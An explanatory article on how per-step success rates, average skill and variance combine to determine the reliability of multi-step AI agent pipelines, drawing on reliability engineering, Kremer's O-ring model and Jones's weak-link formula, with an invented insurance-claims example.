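# Variance, Average Skill and Reliability in AI Agent Pipelines

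## What an AI agent pipeline is and how its steps combine

An AI agent pipeline, or chain, is a series of steps carried out by one or more AI agents, in which later steps use the output of earlier ones. Firms use pipelines to handle insurance claims, write software and answer customers. A single bad step can spoil the final result, so a long pipeline can fail often even if each step usually goes well. Some people conclude that pipelines suffer more from variance, roughly the unevenness of an agent's work, than from low average skill. The arithmetic behind that conclusion comes from reliability engineering, the study of why machines fail. Its counterpart in economics is Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production. In that model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task ruins the value of the others.

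### Agents and pipelines

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. The model reads the result of each action before choosing the next. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers that the AI company Anthropic first published in December 2024, describes agents as "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

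The guide separates agents in this strict sense from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. Some of Anthropic's customers use "agent" for systems that work on their own for long periods, and others use it for systems that follow a fixed workflow. Either kind can form a pipeline. A self-directing agent chooses its steps as it works, so the length of its chain may be unknown beforehand.

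The simplest pipeline is what Anthropic calls prompt chaining, where each call to the model processes the output of the previous call. One call might write an outline, a second might check it against some criteria, and a third might use it to write the document. Developers split work this way to gain accuracy, because each call has an easier task, but the pipeline runs more slowly. They can also add an automatic check, called a gate, between two steps to confirm that the process is still on track. For agents that direct themselves, Anthropic warns of "the potential for compounding errors" and recommends extensive testing in a closed environment.

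Insurers already run pipelines of this kind. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. Nemo has seven agents. A planner starts the work, and a "cyber" agent oversees data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent confirms that there was a storm, a fraud agent checks for fraud and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then summarises the results for a human, who makes the payment decision. The steps before the human review take less than five minutes. Allianz reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time, but this figure does not measure errors. Vendors have since launched products for harder claims. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026)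 covers one that its maker, CLARA Analytics, calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation cases.

### A claims pipeline of 20 steps

A longer, invented pipeline makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A customer's pipe bursts, water ruins some furniture, and the customer sends the insurer a form with photographs and receipts. Agents then do the following:

1. Read the claim form.
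2. Extract the facts: policy number, date, cause, damaged items.
3. Find the policy in the insurer's records.
4. Check that the policy was in force on the date of the loss.
5. Check that it covers the cause.
6. Look for exclusions.
7. Read the photographs and receipts.
8. Match each receipt to an item on the form.
9. Ask the customer for any missing documents.
10. Estimate what each item cost.
11. Compare the claim with the customer's earlier claims.
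12. Look for signs of fraud.
13. Deduct wear and tear.
14. Apply the policy's limits.
15. Subtract the part of the loss that the customer bears.
16. Compute the payment.
17. Record the reasons for the decision.
18. Write to the customer.
19. Order the payment.
20. Update the records and close the claim.

Suppose the pipe burst on 3 April, the customer wrote "03/04", and the agent at step 2 reads this as 4 March. The policy began on 15 March, so the agent at step 4 compares the dates correctly and concludes that the customer was not covered. The only mistake is at step 2, but the later agents rely on the wrong date, and at step 18 the customer gets a clear and courteous letter refusing a valid claim.

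The per-step success rate is the probability that an agent does one step acceptably, given acceptable input. A step's output is acceptable if it meets the acceptance threshold, the lowest quality that is good enough for the next step. The policy number at step 2 has to be exact, but an estimate at step 10 need not be right to the cent. Chain success is the probability that the pipeline's final result is acceptable.

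### The product rule

In engineering, a series system is one that works only if every component works. The claims pipeline is a series system if no later step repairs an earlier mistake. If 1,000 claims enter and each step has a success rate of 95%, 950 claims are still sound after step 1. Step 2 spoils 5% of those, leaving about 903, and step 3 leaves about 857. After step 20, about 358 sound claims remain, so the chain success is about 36%.

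In symbols, if step *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, chain success *C* over *n* steps is

*C* = *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*,

and when all the steps have the same rate *p*, this becomes *C* = *pⁿ*.

| Per-step success rate | Chain success, 20 steps | Chain success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising per-step success from 95% to 99% more than doubles the success rate of the 20-step chain because it cuts the failure rate fivefold, from 5% to 1%. When failures are rare, chain success is close to *e* raised to the power −*n*(1 − *p*), where *n*(1 − *p*) is the expected number of bad steps if agents attempt every step with good input. That number is one for both a chain of 20 steps that each fail 5% of the time and a chain of 100 steps that each fail 1% of the time, and both chains succeed a little over a third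 of the time.

A series system is also less reliable than its least reliable step. If nineteen steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 80% of the time, the system succeeds 66% of the time, because the other steps sometimes fail even when the weakest one succeeds.

The plain product assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds of success at another. ReliaSoft's *System Analysis Reference*, a manual for reliability engineers, gives a more general rule that always holds for a series system. Where the failure of one component affects the others, each factor must be a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Multiplying rates from separate tests of each step can therefore give the wrong result. If illegible handwriting defeats two steps on the same claims, the second step lowers the pipeline's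 success rate only a little, because the first has already failed on those claims. PTC's *Product Rule*, another engineering manual, covers the extreme case, in which two items always fail together. Two steps that each succeed 95% of the time then succeed together 95% of the time, not the 90% that the plain product gives. Real agents' errors are not independent, so the figures in the table are a baseline rather than a forecast.

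By the same rule, for a chain of *n* equal steps to reach an overall success rate of *R*, each step needs a success rate of *R*^(1/*n*). A 90% target requires about 99.5% per step over the 20 steps of the claims pipeline, and about 99.9% per step over 100 steps. Dividing the allowed failure rate by the number of steps gives a close approximation, so a 10% failure rate over 100 steps allows 0.1% per step.

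The same calculation shows when splitting a job into smaller parts, as prompt chaining does, improves reliability. If a model does a job in one call with 80% success, a chain of four calls does better only when each call succeeds more than 94.6% of the time. Adding steps therefore helps only if it makes each step easy enough to reach the required success rate.

### Lusser's law

The rule for series systems is named after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War, although multiplying independent probabilities is a much older idea. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, repeat a post-war report that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launching pad or fell into the English Channel, despite high-quality parts and careful attention to detail. By this account, Lusser analysed the missile as a system and derived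 the product law, which explained how a machine made of good parts could still be unreliable. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* places Lusser in the V-1 test programme at Peenemünde and later at the US Army's Redstone Arsenal, where he wrote numerous papers on reliability.

American missile engineers were using the same calculation by the early 1950s. In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Richard Carhart (1952) calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work about 60% of the time. With 300 such components, it would work 5% of the time. He also calculated that to keep the failure rate to 5%, the usual tolerance for piloted aircraft, the components of a 50-component missile would need an average reliability of 99.9%. Carhart noted that most missile parts had no backup, whereas in an aircraft a copilot or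 standby equipment can take over when something fails.

His paper also describes how hard it can be to find out which component failed. After the war the Americans fired 68 captured V-2 rockets. Of these, 36 failed, and engineers established the cause in only 6 cases. A wrong result at the end of a series system shows that at least one component failed, but often doesn't show which. An insurer who finds the mistaken refusal letter at step 18 has to work back through the claim to find the misread date, though saved outputs from each step make this easier than finding the fault in a crashed rocket.

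### Mean, variance and tail

The mean of a set of results is their average. The variance measures how widely the results spread around the mean, and is calculated as the average of their squared distances from it. The tail is the rare, worst results in the set.

Two agents that compute payments for the same 100 claims can have the same mean error but different variances and tails. Suppose the first overpays every claim by $10, and the second gets 99 claims exactly right and overpays one by $1,000. Both have a mean error of $10, so an insurer who looked only at the average would see no difference between them. The first has a variance of zero and no tail, because all its errors are the same size. The second has a variance of 9,900 squared dollars, 99% of which comes from the one bad claim.

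An old engineering example gives reason to think that this kind of spread does harm. Carhart considered a rocket motor whose thrust must stay within certain limits. Its reliability is the share of motors that stay within those limits for the required time, and this share tends to fall when performance varies more, whether because of poor quality control or harsh conditions. The claim that pipelines suffer from variance is most naturally read the same way, with the quality of an agent's output in place of thrust and an acceptance threshold in place of the limits.

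### What the claim leaves open

The product rule supports that claim less than it seems to, because the formula has no separate term for variance. The fall from 95% at each step to 36% for the chain comes from compounding an average success rate over 20 steps.

Nor can anyone set variance against the average for a single step that either passes or fails. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The mean is then the success rate *p*. A success lies 1 − *p* above the mean and happens with probability *p*, and a failure lies *p* below it and happens with probability 1 − *p*, so the variance is

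*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the success rate determines the variance, which is 0.0475 at a 95% success rate and 0.0099 at 99%. An agent that fails every time has zero variance, so low variance alone doesn't show that an agent performs well.

The same thing happens with the outcome consistency score in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public comparison of 15 agents. The score measures how consistently an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. It equals (2*p* − 1)², or 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the observed success rate on the task. An agent that succeeds on nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and so does an agent that fails on nine out of ten. The score usefully describes steadiness, but for any one task it adds no information beyond the success rate.

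The claim therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies what varies. The outcome may vary when the same agent repeats the same task, or the agent's chance of success may vary from one task to another. Either kind of variation can produce the same average. An agent with a 70% success rate may have a 70% chance on every insurance claim, or it may always settle seven kinds of claim in ten and never the other three. Actual agents show a mixture. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of everyday office work, the best agent solved 84.0% of 94 tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0% in all three. Success rates may also differ between the steps of one chain, and the quality of the output may differ even among results that all pass. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds the path an agent takes and the money and computing time it uses, which can change from run to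 run while the outcome stays the same. Failures also differ in size. A misspelt name in a letter and a payment to the wrong person are both failures at one step, but they cost an insurer different amounts.

To judge the claim, one has to answer several questions:

- When does work in a chain behave as Kremer's model has it, with qualities that multiply?
- With the average held fixed, which kinds of variance lower chain success, which make no difference and which raise it?
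- Do the errors of real agents build up as fast as the product rule predicts?
- When do checks and repeated attempts remove errors, and when do the same errors come back?
- How can testers measure consistency and rare failures, which an average hides?
- How much is a more reliable agent worth to a firm that can also pay people to check its work?
- Does commercial pressure favour steady models over ones that are more brilliant and less even?

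## The O-ring model of production

Multiplying success rates shows how often a chain works. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the same multiplication to derive which workers a firm should put in the chain, what it should pay them and where each should go.

Kremer wanted to explain why incomes differ so much between countries. Output per head in the United States was about twenty times that of Bangladesh, even after adjusting for prices, and differences in machinery alone could not plausibly account for the gap. He argued that small differences in skill could explain it if production consists of many tasks and a mistake in any one can destroy most of the product's value. The model is named after the rubber seals, called O-rings, on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because the O-rings malfunctioned in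 a cold launch. Kremer also notes that shops sell slightly flawed clothes at half price, and that a company can fail because of bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

### The production function

Kremer's formula for expected output is

E(*y*) = *k*^*a* × (*q₁* × *q₂* × … × *qₙ*) × *n* × *B*.

- E(*y*) is expected output, meaning the average over many repetitions.
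- *k* is capital, such as machines and buildings, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly output grows with capital.
- *qᵢ* is the skill of the worker who does task *i*.
- *n* is the number of tasks. For simplicity each task takes one worker, so *n* is also the size of the team.
- *B* is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when the team does every task perfectly.

A team of five with one unit of capital and a *B* of $100 produces $500 if every worker is perfect. If each worker has a skill of 0.95, expected output is 0.95⁵ × $500, or about $387.

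Kremer defines a worker's skill, *q*, as the expected share of the product's full value that remains after the worker has done the task. This is not quite a success rate, so very different workers can have the same *q*. The table lists his three examples of a *q* of 0.95 and adds the variance of each and the share of work that would pass if the next step accepted only work worth at least 93% of full value.

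| Worker | Results | *q* | Variance | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Perfect 95% of the time, worthless 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 95% |
| Steady | Always 95% of full value | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| Uneven | Perfect half the time, 90% of full value half the time | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 50% |

In Kremer's model, a firm would pay these three workers the same. He assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so the expected value of the product depends only on each worker's average, and that firms are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. The variance of one worker's results therefore does not affect that worker's wage. Variance does matter when there is an acceptance threshold, but higher variance does not always mean fewer passes. The all-or-nothing worker has the largest variance and still passes far more often than the uneven one.

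For the all-or-nothing worker, *q* equals the per-step success rate. Kremer's product then becomes the product rule, which *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies to sequences of agents.

Kremer's O-ring model also assumes that, within a single chain, two workers cannot replace one who is twice as productive, whereas economists usually assume they can. Two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good chef, for example, and the same goes for advertising copywriters and quarterbacks. A weak task therefore limits output in a way that adding workers cannot fix. If skill halves at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, however good the rest of the team is.

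The number of tasks, *n*, represents the number of places where something can go wrong, so dividing a job more finely does not by itself make it riskier. In Kremer's example, a waiter's work could count as one task with a skill of 0.97 or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the bill) with a skill of about 0.99 each. A car has a higher *n* than a bicycle because more things can go wrong in making it.

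### Complementarity and matching

Improving one worker raises output by an amount that depends on everyone else. In calculus, the gain from a small increase in *qᵢ* is

∂*y*/∂*qᵢ* = (product of all the other *q*s) × *nBk*^*a*.

Differentiating again, this time with respect to the product of the other workers' skills, gives *nBk*^*a*. This positive cross-derivative means that the workers' skills are complements, so improving one worker's skill adds more output when the rest of the team is more skilled. With two tasks, and units chosen so that a perfect pair produces 1, output is *q₁* × *q₂*. Replacing a worker of skill 0.6 with one of skill 0.9 then adds 0.27 if the partner's skill is 0.9, but only 0.18 if it is 0.6.

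Suppose an economy has four workers, with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, who work in pairs.

| Arrangement | One pair | Other pair | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Mixed | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 1.08 |

Pairing workers of equal skill produces 0.09 more than mixing them. This gain is the square of the gap in skill, (0.9 − 0.6)², so it is positive whenever the workers' skills differ. Bidding between firms leads to this pairing without any planning. A firm that already has a worker of skill 0.9 will pay up to 0.27 more for a second one than for a worker of skill 0.6. A firm that has a worker of skill 0.6 will pay only up to 0.18 more, so the first firm outbids it. Economists call this positive assortative matching. Kremer uses it to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local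 branches, and why Charlie Parker played with Dizzy Gillespie.

Complementarity also affects which tasks a firm automates. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans describes how he and Avi Goldfarb applied Kremer's model to workers who divide their time between tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the benefit of automating one step depends on the steps next to it.

### Why pay rises faster than skill

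If we ignore capital, a firm whose *n* workers all have skill *q* produces *qⁿ* × *nB*. Competition between firms pushes profit to zero, so the workers share the whole output and each earns *qⁿB*.

In the two-person example, each worker of skill 0.9 earns half of 0.81, or 0.405, and each worker of skill 0.6 earns half of 0.36, or 0.18. The better worker is 1.5 times as skilled and earns 2.25 times as much. At these wages no firm wants a mixed pair, which would cost 0.585 and produce 0.54.

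The effect grows with the number of tasks. A worker of skill 0.99 is only about 4% better than one of skill 0.95, but earns 1.2 times as much in a five-task process and 2.3 times as much in a twenty-task process. Capital widens the gap further, because mistakes waste the rent on machines and firms therefore give more machines to workers who make fewer mistakes. This raises the exponent from *n* to *n*/(1 − *a*). If *a* is one third, the worker of skill 0.99 earns 3.4 times as much in the twenty-task process. Firms with long processes therefore bid the most for reliable workers, and Kremer suggests that this is partly why rich countries build aircraft and poor ones make textiles.

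The matching result holds more generally than the result that pay rises steeply with skill. Matching occurs under any production function that treats the tasks alike and has a positive cross-derivative. Pay rises faster than skill only when improving everyone's skill by 1% raises output by more than 1%. Kremer gives a variant, the product of the skills raised to a small power, in which firms still match workers of similar skill but pay differs less than skill does. He treats which version fits an industry as an empirical question. A pipeline in which any failed step spoils the result fits his main version, because its success rate is the full product of the steps' success rates.

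### Placing the more reliable worker late

The order of the tasks has made no difference so far, but it matters when workers can spot a ruined product and stop work on it. In Kremer's account of Rembrandt's studio, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A mistake wastes all the work done before it, so in the sequential version of the model the most skilled workers take the last stages.

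Kremer uses prices to prove that more skilled workers hold the later stages. A half-finished product is worth more at each successive stage. If a less skilled worker holds a later stage than a more skilled one, the two can raise their joint income by swapping places, so the original arrangement cannot last. Their gain is the difference in price between the two stages times the difference in their skill.

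Two AI agents can illustrate the saving. Each step costs $1, and one agent succeeds 90% of the time and the other 99%. The firm notices every failure immediately and discards the unit.

- **Weaker agent first.** The firm starts 1,000 units and spends $1,000 on the first step. It spends $900 on the second, because 900 units survive, and 891 finished units are good. Each costs $1,900 ÷ 891, or about $2.13.
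- **Weaker agent last.** The first step again costs $1,000, but 990 units survive and the second step costs $990. The firm still gets 891 good units, at about $2.23 each.

The order of the steps changes the cost but not the success rate, which stays at 89.1%. Putting the weak step first saves more in longer chains. In a chain of twenty $1 steps, nineteen with a 99% success rate and one with 80%, a good result costs about $22.55 if the weak step comes first and $27.55 if it comes last.

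All of this depends on noticing failures early. If the firm discovers them only at the end, it pays for both steps on every unit, and each good unit costs about $2.24 in either order. A check between the two steps saves $100 per 1,000 units when the weaker agent goes first, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than ten cents a unit. Agents often miss errors from earlier steps on their own. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked wrong numbers injected into a chain of agents that all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors remained at the end. Automatic checks after every handoff cut this to 16.2%, but a single check at the end lowered it by only 2.3 percentage points, because no agent remained to use a correction.

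Order can also change the success rate itself, because a later agent may repair or spoil an earlier agent's work, a possibility Kremer's model leaves out. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, had three models answer multiple-choice questions in turn. Each saw the previous answers, and the last answer counted. On 127 programming questions, the order GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.2%, and the reverse order scored 71.7%. GPT-4o scored 69.3% on its own, so when it came last it seems to have replaced many correct answers from Gemini, the strongest of the three, with wrong ones. On 263 questions from standardised exams, however, putting Gemini first scored higher, at 87.1% against 81.4%. The gap on the programming questions disappeared when Barrak gave the models a structured format for handing over their work. These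 models are now old, but the experiment is a reason to test the order of a pipeline rather than assume that the best model belongs at the end.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

Kremer takes the supply of workers at each level of skill as fixed. In the example above, the economy has only two workers of skill 0.9. A firm that uses AI can run as many copies of a model as it will pay for. It can fill all four positions with the better agent and produce 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, so it doesn't have to decide which agents to pair.

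The firm has to decide whether improving a step is worth the price. If a good final result is worth $10 and the other steps all succeed together 80% of the time, raising one step's success rate from 0.6 to 0.9 is worth $10 × 0.8 × 0.3 = $2.40 per run. If the other steps all succeed together only 40% of the time, the same improvement is worth $1.20. The skills are still complements, but the firm compares the gain with a list price instead of bidding against other firms for a scarce worker.

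Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, measured this trade-off with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs one fortieth as much per unit of text. In their pipeline, one agent plans a piece of code, another writes it, and a third reviews and corrects it. On 85 tasks that each required several interlocking functions, a team with Opus in all three roles succeeded in 87.8% of runs. Using Haiku as planner and reviewer lowered the success rate to 77.3% and the cost per solved task from 9.0 to 4.3 cents. Which team is better depends on how much a failure costs. The result does not show whether the weaker planning or the weaker review caused the drop, since Haiku did both and the reviewer's version was the one graded. On these tasks, a single call to Opus did better than either team, succeeding in 90.2% of runs at 2.9 cents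 per solved task.

Other mixed teams have lost almost nothing. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the best combination of model and instructions for each role. Across five benchmarks, its mixed teams averaged 70.4 points, against 69.8 for the best team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role, and cost 85% less to run. The mixed teams were ahead on two benchmarks, behind on two and level on one, so the safest reading is that they matched the uniform team. The instructions mattered too, since the average fell to 66.4 when the researchers settled them before assigning the models.

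The search assigned two of the more capable models to 79% of the reasoning and verification roles, but to only 48% of the formatting and summarising roles. *Dr. MAS* (2026) reports a similar pattern with much smaller models in a search system. Using a larger model as the verifier, with smaller ones searching and answering, worked almost as well as using the larger model in every role and cost 41.8% less.

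These teams break the rule of matching like with like, for a reason Kremer anticipated. His main model treats all tasks as equally sensitive to skill, but he notes that an orchestra may depend more on its violinist than on its cellist, and that the best arrangement can then put people of different skill together. A firm with cheap copies should likewise spend first on the steps where a better model changes the final result most.

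In the main model, a worker's skill is also a single number that applies to every task, but an AI model's skill can vary by task. In Barrak's tests, GPT-4o working alone beat Claude Sonnet on the programming questions (69% to 54%) but lost to it on logic questions (67% to 80%). Because each was better at one kind of question, a firm has no overall skill ranking to use when matching them.

Agents also weaken the assumption that quantity cannot replace quality, because a firm can rerun a step for a few cents and keep the better output, provided it has a way to identify which is better. Kremer considers the human equivalent, a second pilot who takes over if the first one fails. A pair then fails only when both members fail, so its success rate is 1 − (1 − *q₁*)(1 − *q₂*). The cross-derivative becomes negative, because a better first pilot reduces the value of a better backup, and the matching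 result reverses. With skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, pairs of equals produce 0.99 + 0.84 = 1.83, and mixed pairs produce 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92.

This arithmetic again assumes independent mistakes, but copies of one model may fail on the same inputs. Shared failures raise the success rate of successive steps above the product of their individual rates, but they make a backup less useful. If two copies each succeed on 90% of claims and always fail on the same ones, a firm that pays for the second copy as a backup still succeeds on only 90%, rather than the 99% it would reach if failures were independent. Experiments with teams whose members answer the same question fit this pattern. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found no benefit from replicating any single leading model, while teams of different models did better.

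### Weak links

A flaw in one part of a product does not always ruin it. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, calls Kremer's model the extreme case and proposes a formula in which the strength of the connection between inputs can vary. In his example, knowing how to make socks is of little use to a firm that cannot import knitting machines, find spare parts or count on the electricity supply, but a firm in a rich country can usually work around a problem with one input.

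For *n* inputs *z₁* to *zₙ*, Jones's formula amounts to

*Y* = [(*z₁*^*η* + … + *zₙ*^*η*) ÷ *n*]^(1/*η*),

which statisticians call a power mean. The number *η* (eta) sets how far a strong input can make up for a weak one. The lower it is, the more weight the weakest inputs carry. The table applies the formula to two inputs of 0.9 and 0.6.

| Rule | *η* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Best input alone counts | +∞ | 0.90 |
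| Ordinary average | 1 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.73 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.72 |
| Worst input alone counts | −∞ | 0.60 |
| Kremer's product | (not a power mean) | 0.54 |

Jones thinks *η* is below zero for the goods firms buy from one another, because more transport is a poor substitute for missing electricity. Even then, output stays above the worst input as long as *η* is finite, whereas Kremer's product falls below it, as in any series system.

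The two formulas differ most in long chains. Twenty inputs of 0.95 have a power mean of 0.95 whatever the value of *η*, but their product is 0.36. Under Jones's formula, length alone does not reduce output, which falls below the ordinary average only when the inputs are uneven. Pairing workers of similar skill still raises output, but by less. With the harmonic mean, the four workers from the earlier example produce 1.50 in matched pairs and 1.44 in mixed ones, a gain of 4% instead of 8%.

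The better formula depends on the pipeline. A product suits the insurance claim, because a misread date leads to a wrong refusal and an excellent letter does nothing to make up for it. If agents write the chapters of a market report, a strong analysis can partly make up for a dull introduction, so a power mean describes the result better.

Weak links limit the quantity of work as well as its quality. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and none can fully replace another. If machines did every task but one in unlimited quantity, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In Allianz's system for food spoilage claims, a human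 makes every payment decision, so the company can pay no more claims in a day than its staff can review, however fast the seven agents run.

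## Which kinds of variance lower the success of a chain

In Kremer's model, a firm has no reason to prefer a steady worker to an erratic one with the same average, but it does have a reason if work must meet an acceptance threshold. Whether variance harms a chain depends on what varies and what stays fixed. An agent's output quality may vary around a threshold, some steps may be harder than others, each step may add its own random noise to the product's value, or a whole run may go well or badly. Depending on the case, variance can cut the success of a 20-step chain from 97% to 25%, leave the average result unchanged, or raise chain success from 36% to 48%.

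### Quality around an acceptance threshold

Suppose that each step's output has a quality score, and that the next step can use anything that scores at least 0.80. An agent's scores differ from one attempt to the next and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The mean of the scores, *μ*, is the agent's average skill. Their standard deviation, *σ*, is the square root of their variance and shows how erratic the agent is. If *T* is the threshold, a step passes with probability

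*p* = Φ((*μ* − *T*)/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The fraction (*μ* − *T*)/*σ* is the agent's margin, meaning the distance between its average work and the threshold, counted in standard deviations. If the steps are independent, a 20-step chain succeeds with probability *p*²⁰.

| Agent | Mean | Standard deviation | Margin | Steps that pass | 20-step chains that succeed |
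|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.85 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 99.4% | 88% |
| Skilled but erratic | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 25% |
| Skilled, half as erratic | 0.92 | 0.04 | 3.0 | 99.9% | 97% |

The erratic agent does better work on average than the steady one but completes only 25% of chains, compared with 88%. The spread in its work is responsible, since an agent with the erratic agent's mean and half its standard deviation completes 97% (last row). To match the steady agent's margin of 2.5, the erratic agent would need a standard deviation of 0.048 or a mean of 1.00.

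Longer chains require wider margins. A 90% success rate requires a margin of about 2.6 standard deviations over 20 steps and about 3.1 over 100. The extra half a standard deviation means raising the mean by 0.01 for an agent with a standard deviation of 0.02, and by 0.04 for an agent with a standard deviation of 0.08.

The threshold can vary too. In the claims pipeline, a rough estimate of an item's cost may be enough for most claims, but a claim close to the policy's limit needs a more exact one. Engineers add the two variances when both the load on a part and the part's strength vary, and the same method works here. If the threshold has a standard deviation of *σ_T*, the margin becomes (*μ* − *T*)/√(*σ*² + *σ_T*²). When the threshold varies independently from step to step with a *σ_T* of 0.02, the steady agent's chain success falls from 88% to 46%, while the erratic agent's falls only from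 25% to 22%. Even a small variation in the threshold can therefore greatly reduce the chain success of a steady agent that works close to it.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate business software. On one task, about reimbursing expenses, the models Opus and Qwen each scored 0.80 in their best run, but Qwen's scores varied more between runs, so its best score was not typical. Across the benchmark, scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar part of an interface may have too few left to recover, so a small difference early in a run can become a large one by the end.

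The effect of spread on the pass rate depends on where the mean lies relative to the threshold. When the mean is above the threshold, a larger *σ* shrinks the margin and lowers *p*. When it equals the threshold, *p* is 50% whatever the spread. When it is below the threshold, the margin is negative, and a larger *σ* brings it closer to zero and raises *p*, because only unusually good attempts can pass and more spread produces more of them. With a threshold of 0.80, an agent with a mean of 0.78 passes 16% of the time if its standard deviation is 0.02 and 40% of the time if it is 0.08.

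This reversal matters when one hard step sits among easy ones. Suppose nineteen steps each pass 99.4% of the time and the remaining step, perhaps reading a badly blurred receipt, has a mean quality of 0.78. The chain succeeds 14% of the time with a steady agent at the hard step and 36% with an erratic one. A firm might sensibly use a steady agent for most of the work and an erratic one where the steady agent's usual output isn't good enough. The reversal doesn't help a chain in which every step is too hard, because at 40% per step, a 20-step chain succeeds about once in 85 million runs.

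The formula also assumes that the agents' scores follow the same bell-shaped distribution. The results of Kremer's all-or-nothing and uneven workers do not, which is why the worker with the larger variance could pass more often. For any distribution, success depends on the share of outputs that fall below the threshold, and the variance is only a rough guide to that share.

In this example, "average skill" means average quality. If skill is measured by per-step success rate instead, the erratic agent is less skilled, at 93.3% against 99.4% for the other agent. Variance in quality harms the chain only by lowering that rate, so a firm that knows its agents' success rates would count this kind of variance twice if it also subtracted something for it.

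### Steps of unequal difficulty

Now hold the average success rate fixed and let it differ from step to step. If two steps have success rates of *m* + *d* and *m* − *d*, their average is *m* and their product is

(*m* + *d*)(*m* − *d*) = *m*² − *d*²,

which is largest when *d* is zero. In a longer chain, replacing any two unequal rates by their average raises the product in the same way, so the product is largest when all the rates are equal. Mathematicians call this the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, or AM-GM. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers, and it never exceeds their ordinary average.

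The size of the loss follows from logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Write each success rate as *m* + *dᵢ*, where the differences *dᵢ* add up to zero. When they are small,

ln(*m* + *dᵢ*) ≈ ln *m* + *dᵢ*/*m* − *dᵢ*²/(2*m*²).

Over all *n* steps the middle terms cancel, which leaves

ln *C* ≈ *n* × (ln *m* − *s*²/(2*m*²)),

where *C* is chain success and *s*² is the variance of the success rates across the steps. The spread enters only as a square. Halving it cuts the loss to a quarter, and a small spread costs almost nothing. A fall in the average, by contrast, costs roughly in proportion to its size. In mathematical terms, the average has a first-order effect and the spread a second-order one.

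Ten steps with a success rate of 0.95 give a chain success of 60%. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.59 have the same average but give 54%. The geometric mean of the uneven chain is 0.940, so the one weak step lowers the chain's success as much as lowering all ten steps by one percentage point would. The approximation is rather loose for a spread this large, but *On a result of Cartwright and Field* (Gao, 2017) restates an inequality with exact limits. The gap between the ordinary average and the geometric mean is at least *s*² divided by twice the largest rate, and at most *s*² divided by twice the smallest. Here the variance *s*² is 0.0144, so the gap is between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points.

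A moderate spread in step reliability lowers a chain's success rate only slightly. Twenty steps that each succeed with probability 0.95 give a chain that succeeds 35.8% of the time, while ten steps at 0.99 and ten at 0.91 give 35.2%. Lowering every step from 0.95 to 0.94 has a larger effect, reducing the chain's success rate to 29%. Variance does matter when one step almost always fails. For example, a chain with nineteen perfect steps and one that never works always fails, even though its steps also average 95%.

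Differences in reliability between steps show where to make improvements, even when they barely lower the chain's success. In the ten-step chain, raising the weak step from 0.59 to 0.99 lifts chain success from 54% to 90%, while making one of the other steps perfect adds half a percentage point.

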